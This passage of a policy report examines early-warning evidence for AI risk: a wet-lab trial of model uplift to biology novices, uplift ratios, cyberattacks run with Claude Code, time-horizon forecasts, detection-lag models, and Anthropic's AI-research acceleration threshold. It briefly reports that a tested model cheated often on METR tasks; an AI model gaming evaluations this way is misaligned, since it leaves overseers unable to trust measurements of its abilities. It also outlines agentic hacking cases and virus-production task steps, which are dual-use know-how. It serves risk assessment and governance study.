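But the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so accuracy was being lost between the model's answer and the person's. The kind of mistake that loses marks on a written test can kill the cells in a laboratory experiment.

#### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial by Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology. The trial was much larger than earlier experiments, which were small. In one of these, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, staff with no laboratory experience were asked to insert DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a small protein. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025)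 describes that experiment.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and firewalls blocked the internet-only group's access to AI tools.

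For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received goals, equipment and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. The virus doesn't cause disease, and the tasks were separate, so nobody built a dangerous virus from start to finish. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

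Four people (5.2 percent) in the group with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the group without them. The model group's observed success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models having more than doubled the success rate or cut it to about a quarter.

The models may have helped with some individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was larger and significant, though the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the increased chance of a false positive. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues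 pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

For DNA assembly, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, so people who used them chose the right materials no more often than people who didn't, though they asked for their first materials sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Sterile technique may be easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading about it.

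Participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

The trial's biggest weakness is its small number of successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rate they saw in the internet-only group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do, but they may have had a smaller effect that it missed.

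#### Measuring uplift

The internet-only group makes these results informative. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticise red-team reports for rarely including such a comparison. Red teamers typically stop when a model produces harmful content, without asking what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. Controlled trials with people were scarce in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, so it tested planning but not laboratory work.

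Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple ratio:

*U* = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

A *U* of 1 means the model adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues' result gives a *U* of 4.16, while the wet-lab trial gives 1.25 for cell culture and 0.79 for the core sequence. Vaccaro and colleagues also want testers to run the model alone, to learn whether the person contributes anything. That is easy for tasks done on a computer, but a language model can't do bench work without a person or robot to carry it out.

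The ratio is unreliable when few people succeed without the model. If nobody does, *U* is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But in a trial of this size, a single success in the model group, which could be luck, would raise the flag if nobody in the other group succeeded. Testers should report the raw counts along with the ratio.

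Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that a statistically nonsignificant result doesn't establish safety. They say researchers should first decide how large an effect would be worrying, such as a *U* of 5, and then show that the real effect is smaller. By that standard the wet-lab trial offers some reassurance, because the confidence interval for the core sequence has an upper limit of 2.62. If the threshold had been 2, the same trial would have been inconclusive.

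Someone still has to connect such a ratio to harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median estimate of the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage was 0.3 percent. When respondents were asked to suppose that a future trial found 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and 5 percent without, the median rose to 0.7 percent. A fivefold rise in laboratory success roughly doubled the perceived risk. Nobody can check these estimates in advance, but they show how much the respondents expect the indicator to matter.

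The survey also tested how well people could predict bench results from what they knew about the models.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected models to help, and the virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions. This counts against using knowledge tests to predict what novices can do in the lab, at least until someone adjusts for the gap between test scores and lab performance.

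#### Why the trial came too late

The models in the trial were becoming outdated before it ended. Participants began on 26 June with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models of that generation. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the trial's authors, reports that four new frontier models launched during the trial. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

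Anthropic likewise says that "an extensive wet-lab trial" it supported had limited value because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. It doesn't name the trial, but it probably means this one, since the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund Active Site's work and Anthropic staff advised on it. The timing fits less well. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, described the results of a large randomised trial as "forthcoming" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on 24 February, six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper. He added that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, nine months after it had tightened its safeguards. Anthropic calls this state the "zone of ambiguity".

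More money alone wouldn't remove the delay. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests developers run on each model in between. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose using past trials to estimate statistically how much uplift goes with a given change in benchmark scores. But researchers would need more than one large trial to fit that relationship for bench work.

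Researchers could also get an earlier signal from a trial by recording how far each person gets. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each step except the final one in DNA assembly. Partial progress doesn't produce a virus, but it could increase before the rate of complete success does. This analysis was exploratory, so a later trial would have to show that faster progress with one generation of models precedes more finished work with the next.

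Even a perfect trial with novices would not show how much AI helps experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can let experts test and refine far more designs than before. These experts may already have the bench skills that the novices lacked. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

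### Cyber: did the tests come first?

Researchers have a better chance of checking old warnings about hacking, because an attacker needs no laboratory and attacks are frequent enough to compare with earlier findings. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that "capture the flag" tests, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, cover only part of what real attackers do.

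Hackers were using AI models for simple tasks before the models scored well on hacking tests. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. Anthropic's best model at the time failed nearly all the problems in Cybench, a test of hacking skill. A state's hackers can save time with a model that can't hack well by itself, so anyone waiting for a high score would have missed this misuse.

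Tests did come before real attacks in which the model does much of the work. By March 2025, Anthropic had reported both the rise in its models' Cybench scores and the Incalmo result. In August it disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations. In November it described a spying operation that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools and directed it at about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases.

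The warning was therefore published about five months before the first of these disclosures and six months before Anthropic detected the spies. The real lead time was shorter, because attackers start before anyone catches them. There may also have been earlier cases elsewhere, since a company sees only the misuse of its own models.

The Incalmo experiment meets most of the conditions better than the Cybench score does. It had a clear causal path, and it identified the combination of a capable model and software that lets it act, which attackers later used. But the match is visible only in hindsight, because Anthropic did not say by when it expected such attacks. To build a track record, testers would have to state beforehand which finding predicts which kind of attack, and by when, and then count both failed and correct predictions.

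## How far ahead a finding can warn

A test result describes a model that already exists. To turn it into a warning with a date, a forecaster has to estimate how fast models are improving and how much more they must improve before the danger is present. Forecasters do this by extending a trend, inferring one ability from others, or asking well-informed people.

### Extending a trend

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has a record long enough to extend. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months for years, but by April 2026 it was doubling every three to four months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the faster pace at about tenfold per year, which means a doubling every 3.6 months. If the doubling time *D* stays the same, models with a horizon of *H* hours will reach *L*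 hours after a time

*t* = *D* × log₂(*L* / *H*).

METR's late-2025 result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can serve as an example. Starting from METR's estimate and the two ends of its plausible range, the formula gives these waiting times until models reach 20 hours, the horizon below which METR thought a tenfold speed-up of AI research out of reach:

| Horizon at the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
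|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 28 months | 14 months |
| 2 h 42 min | 20 months | 10 months |
| 6 hours | 12 months | 6 months |

The same test result could therefore give six months of warning or more than two years. Uncertainty about the model's current ability widens this range about as much as uncertainty about the pace of progress.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about seven months later, which provides a partial check on the two trends. The fast trend predicts a horizon of about 10 hours by then, and the slow trend about five and a half. METR's figure was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is close to the fast trend. But the model cheated so often that METR did not consider this figure robust.

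The measure is also running short of hard tasks. METR's January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). Once a model can do most of these, the whole estimate depends on its few failures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) warned that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

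A forecaster must also decide how reliable a model has to be before it is dangerous. Besides its headline 50 percent time horizon, METR publishes an 80 percent horizon, which comes from the same fitted curve and is always much shorter. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised for a day needs the 80 percent figure or something stricter. A criminal who can try again after each failure may need much less than 50 percent reliability, so a warning date based on the 50 percent trend could be too late.

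Finally, the forecast depends on the shape of the curve chosen, because curves that fit the past about equally well can lead to very different dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared seven shapes, from a straight line to an exponential, when it studied whether AI capabilities had accelerated. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. This is plausible because a company can raise a small budget tenfold much more easily than a large one. But evidence from Anthropic up to October 2026 points to faster progress, although on a different measure.

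### Inferring one ability from others

A new danger often has no trend to extend. Forecasters can then use a broader measure with a longer history, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Such an index typically gives each model an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *B* and a steepness *a*, and assumes that the model's expected score on the test is

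1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *B*))).

A model scores 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model's ability rises by 15 points a year and that a new hacking test's difficulty is 10 points above the best model's current ability. The best model should then reach 50 percent on the test in about eight months.

This works as long as the abilities keep improving together. If developers put most of their effort into programming, the index may rise while biology ability stays the same, or the reverse. Test scores are an even less reliable guide to real harm. In the 2025 wet-lab trial, models that did very well on written virology questions gave novices no detectable advantage on the core tasks.

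### Asking forecasters

People can consider factors that a curve leaves out, but their record of forecasting AI is poor. In a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when a model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, so the typical forecast was too late by about five years or more. The experts had estimated that such a model would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, so by their own estimate the higher risk already applied.

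Forecasters overestimated how much models would help novices in the wet-lab trial. They expected practical help in biology too early, even though they expected models to score highly on biology tests later than they did. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to ask separately when a model will pass a test and when it will help someone in a laboratory.

Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasters in 2024 to predict how future models would do on its dangerous-capability tests. Questions about named tests have definite answers, unlike questions about "dangerous AI". But the forecasts can be scored only if someone keeps running the same tests on later models.

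Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 15 to 30 percent for the year. METR's central estimates for Anthropic in October 2026 imply a speed-up of about 80 percent, roughly three to five times what Greenblatt expected. METR's estimates were uncertain enough that the top of his range could still be right.

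*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many forecasters moved their dates for very powerful AI after METR published those estimates. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but if forecasters wait for the measurement to change, polling them adds little warning beyond the measurement itself.

### How weak tests shorten the warning

A forecast also depends on testers noticing what today's models can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how late they might be. It places all dangerous abilities on one scale of severity and uses four main quantities:

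- *y*ₜ is the true level of danger that AI has reached at time *t*.
- *ŷ* is the highest level that tests have detected so far.
- *y*\* is the threshold that decision-makers care about.
- *r*(*y*) is the sensitivity of the tests around level *y*.

The model leaves out false alarms, so *ŷ* is never higher than *y*ₜ. The probability that the tests have detected nothing above a given level *y* is

*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ.

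If the sensitivity is a constant *k* and AI has gone *d* levels past the threshold, the probability that testers still haven't noticed is e^(−*kd*). One level past the threshold, this probability is 14 percent for sensitive tests with *k* = 2 and 61 percent for weak tests with *k* = 0.5.

In the model, poor tests create a *bias* and a *lag*. The bias is the average gap between the detected level of danger and the true one, and it settles at about 1/*k* levels when sensitivity is constant. The lag is the time between danger crossing the threshold and tests detecting it. Bova and colleagues illustrate both on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5 and danger rising by one level per time step.

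| Where testers look | Sensitive tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equally at every level | Almost no chance of missing the crossing; average lag 0.5 steps | Just under 10% chance of missing it; average lag 1.5 steps |
| Very little above level 6 | About 10% chance of missing it; average lag just under 0.5 steps | 40% chance of missing it; average lag 1.27 steps |

The last lag averages only the crossings that testers eventually detect, so a value below 1.5 does not by itself show an improvement. With weak tests that stop soon after the threshold, testers usually notice a crossing early or miss it entirely.

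Putting all the testing effort into the most severe dangers can delay a warning. When Bova and colleagues gave the tests low sensitivity up to level 6 and high sensitivity above it, the average lag grew by about one step. Testers also badly misjudged the danger before the threshold, so the eventual discovery would catch decision-makers unprepared. When the researchers instead moved the threshold up to where the tests were weak, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80 percent. They recommend dividing effort between tests near models' current level and tests for more severe dangers.

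These numbers are illustrative, and the sensitivity of a real set of tests would be hard to estimate. A single scale is also a strong simplification, since an AI model can be good at hacking and poor at biology. But the simplified model still shows that tests, however good, give no advance warning of the threshold itself, because they can't detect a crossing that hasn't happened yet. Decision-makers can get lead time only by forecasting the true level or by setting the threshold some distance below the level that is actually dangerous.

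The effect of faster progress depends on what causes the delay. Bova and colleagues measure delay in steps of AI progress. If testers need a certain number of steps to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, they will notice sooner when progress is faster. But many real delays last a fixed number of months. If a laboratory trial takes a year and AI progress doubles in speed, models will advance twice as far before the results arrive.

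Even early detection can fail as a warning. Bova and colleagues describe developers who dismiss the first signs as false positives and then, under a deadline, use their remaining effort to justify dismissing them. They also warn against reporting risks only after safeguards are in place, because a dangerous model can then look safe before the safeguards are proven.

### The speed-up of AI research at Anthropic

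Anthropic faced the problem of lag in 2026, when it had to judge how much its own models were speeding up its research. Such a speed-up leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for it, and METR calls this an early warning threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" that progress has doubled, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline rate. The baseline includes both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring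 still greater acceleration if it continues.

#### From "very low" to 1.97

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

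METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR later dated the start of the faster trend to October 2025, so progress had probably already sped up by February, although AI may not yet have been the main cause.

By the next report, in August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models did too well on them for the scores to show further progress. The company now rated the risk from automated research as "low", and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that it did so with noticeably less conviction than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was now writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products.

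In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

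That criticism is fair. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was literally accurate but hid how close the call was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

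#### The estimate for October

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

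Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

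The speed-up also depends on the baseline. It is the new rate of progress divided by the old one, so a slow period beforehand makes it look larger. When the analysis included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first is right, part of the apparent acceleration comes from those low scores.

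METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

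Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Her conclusion is about the autumn, so it can be right even if Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

#### What the share filings admitted

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings to the US securities regulator show how its position changed. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after the fact. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had happened before. The amendment also said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

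On 10 November Anthropic said the threshold had been met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the report assessed a single model while the later statement concerned the direction of the company's research.

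The delay arises because much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, according to the filings. A benchmark score can reveal faster progress only after researchers have done the work, trained the model and tested it. Several more models must then follow before anyone can tell a new trend from one unusually good model. Outsiders wait even longer because they see only the public models. Mowshowitz argues that those models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that only the unreleased models ruled this out.

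#### Earlier signs

Measures of how researchers work should change sooner than measures of the models they produce. Cotra's analysis suggests how much sooner, by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

1. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more computing. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
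2. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. To sustain the faster pace for several months, the gain in labour may have to be about tenfold.

On this reasoning, a company's researchers could become several times more productive well before its models were improving twice as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

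But these figures are weak evidence. The polls were emoji votes in a chat program, which METR treated as very loose evidence, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Brinsa also objects that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can produce nothing useful. Cotra's result is very uncertain because it depends on the equal weights in the second step. Researchers would have to follow these measures through more than one acceleration to learn how many months of warning they give.

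### Does a forecast repair the lag?

The words "or expect" let Anthropic treat the second part of its threshold as met before progress has doubled for long enough to show in the data. The company can therefore act earlier, which is the purpose of an early warning threshold, but with a greater risk of a false alarm.

In this case the wording seems to have gained little time. The version of the policy that Cotra quotes took effect in July 2026. In August the private estimate was already almost 2, and Anthropic believed its models were a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. Anyone who expected that trend to hold had good reason to expect a doubling soon. Anthropic had some reason to wait, because it thought its estimate was probably too high and was fairly confident that other causes explained the speed-up of 2025. But by 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried enough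 to urge the whole industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The formal determination came two months after that and about three months after the August report, and at twice the old pace, three months bring as much progress as six months did before.

The determination is also hard to check. As Zinner notes, the filing doesn't name any future models or say how large the expected acceleration will be or when it will happen. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing them. Investors could sue over a misleading filing, which gives the company some reason to be careful, but a lawsuit is a poor way to assess a technical forecast.

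Failing to declare a threshold is a bigger problem than declaring it too early. After a declaration, people can compare the expected acceleration with what follows. A good evaluator with access to the data can find a doubling that has already happened, but if a company expects one and keeps quiet, outsiders may never know. The expectation clause therefore does little to constrain a company that doesn't want to act early, though it helps one that does.

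Anthropic could keep the earlier timing and make its judgement easier to check by recording its forecasts in advance. It could give METR dated predictions of its index score, the pace of progress and AI's share of that progress, and let METR publish later how accurate they were. Outsiders still couldn't verify the determination on the day Anthropic made it, but they would learn over time how far to trust the company's forecasts, including those that led it not to declare anything.

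## Where to set the threshold

Anthropic took months to decide whether it had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research, partly because that threshold is a pace of progress, which nobody can measure quickly. Other quantities, such as training compute, are easier to measure but less closely related to danger. Whoever sets a threshold has to choose what to measure, and then decide how far below the dangerous level a finding should trigger a decision.

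### What a threshold can measure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds for compute, capability and estimated risk. Some company policies also base thresholds on effects that have already happened.

| What it measures | Example | Earliest check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | EU AI Act: 10²⁵ operations | Before training | Poor guide to what a model can do |
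| Ability | A model can guide a novice through making a weapon | Once an early version exists | Depends on the quality of the tests |
| Estimated risk | US aviation: no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour | Once someone has built a risk model | Estimates for AI are unreliable |
| Observed harm or effect | AI progress is already well above its historical pace | After the event | Leaves no lead time |

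Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so a computing threshold gives the earliest signal. But better tools or a little further training can make a model much more capable with very little extra computing power. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a computing threshold only as a first filter, to pick out the models that need a closer look.

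Most companies' policies set the threshold by a model's ability, which is closer to the danger. Estimated risk is closer still, because it combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Other industries rely on such estimates. In Britain, for example, a nuclear plant is considered unacceptable if it poses a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million.

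Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) contains a threshold of the last kind. A model reaches the first level for research acceleration when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Such acceleration is hard to deny once it has happened, but the threshold is crossed only after the fact. Observed harm is more useful for correcting other thresholds. Google considers the number and severity of past incidents, among other things, when judging whether its safeguards are good enough.

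### From acceptable risk to a level of ability

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle and capability thresholds better in practice, so they propose using the first to set the second:

1. Decide how much added risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. Find the ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit, and make that the capability threshold.
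4. Choose safeguards that would bring the estimated risk back under the limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year that a novice causes a deadly epidemic. Novices make *n* serious attempts a year, each with a probability *p* of succeeding without AI, and a model multiplies that probability by the uplift ratio *U*. The added risk is then about

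*n* × *p* × (*U* − 1).

With five attempts a year and a *p* of 1 in 100,000, the limit is reached at *U* = 3, so the capability threshold should be set where a model triples a novice's chances. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the threshold drops to *U* = 1.2. Nobody knows *p* to within a factor of ten. In the 2025 wet-lab trial, the upper end of the confidence interval for the core tasks was 2.62. Taken at face value, that result would put the models below the first threshold but would be inconclusive for the second.

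This is the main objection to risk thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues accept it. They add that a company could produce artificially low estimates to stay under the limit, and that someone must decide how to weigh harms against benefits. In favour of thresholds, they argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see a result and then decide the risk is fine, and that a common limit helps a company spread its safety spending consistently across dangers. They conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, and that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

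It makes sense to use risk estimates to set capability thresholds rather than to decide individual releases, because a bad estimate does less damage when people can argue about it for months than when next week's release depends on it. US nuclear regulators already work this way when they decide which safety measures are adequate.

### Choosing a tripwire

The first AI companies to publish capability thresholds did not explain how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply some reasoning. He uses "tripwire" for an ability that should trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards, and he proposes five criteria:

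- There is a plausible account of how a model with the ability would endanger society.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
- Without them, the damage could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
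- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

The criterion about difficult safeguards keeps the list short. If a developer can remove a risk quickly and easily, it should do so as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without needing an elaborate promise. The damage criterion also excludes more than it first appears to, because Karnofsky counts only the damage that remains after society has reacted. Great skill at fraud might not meet this criterion, since banks would improve their fraud detection after the first incidents.

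He ends up with six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, where one covers helping non-experts and the other covers helping states with moderate resources. Two concern hacking, and the last two are cheap mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and use within about a year. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers would rarely run the limit eval, but they would use it to design tests that are easier to run, each covering something a model must be able to do to pass it. A model that fails one of these easier tests would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval may still lack the dangerous ability, but developers would have no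 practical test left that could show this. Karnofsky therefore thinks they should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly.

The idea fixes a weakness by making people say what evidence would change their minds before they have a stake in the answer, but it is slow to carry out. The wet-lab trial was easier than Karnofsky's example, because participants did the tasks separately, yet its results came out nearly eight months after it began. A limit eval in biology is therefore likely to produce results about models that nobody uses any more.

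### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider group. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. In September and October 2024, 166 of these 379 people answered at least part of the survey. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

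| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
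| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| A model over a risk threshold must not be released, without exception | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were much more certain about who should check thresholds than about where to set them. They also agreed (1.13) that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for a given level of ability. Koessler's proposal got only mild support, although Jonas Schuett worked on both papers.

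Private-sector respondents were less supportive of several kinds of outside control than other respondents. On whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, they averaged 0.5 and everyone else averaged 1.33. On basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, the averages were −0.08 and 0.70. The private-sector averages come from a small group, about a fifth of the respondents who named their sector.

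Experts in the survey gave the strongest support to checking thresholds before release (1.46) and at regular intervals (1.41), and weaker support to checking during training (0.83) or before training (0.46). This is a little worrying for early warning, because a check just before release leaves the least time to prepare. The survey also included no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so we can't tell from it how many experts would rather do without them.

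### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which safeguards must already be in place. Developers who start building them only when a test shows that a model has reached that level will be late. Setting an alert threshold at a lower level of ability lets them start earlier. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer, and its size depends on how far models can advance before the safeguards are ready.

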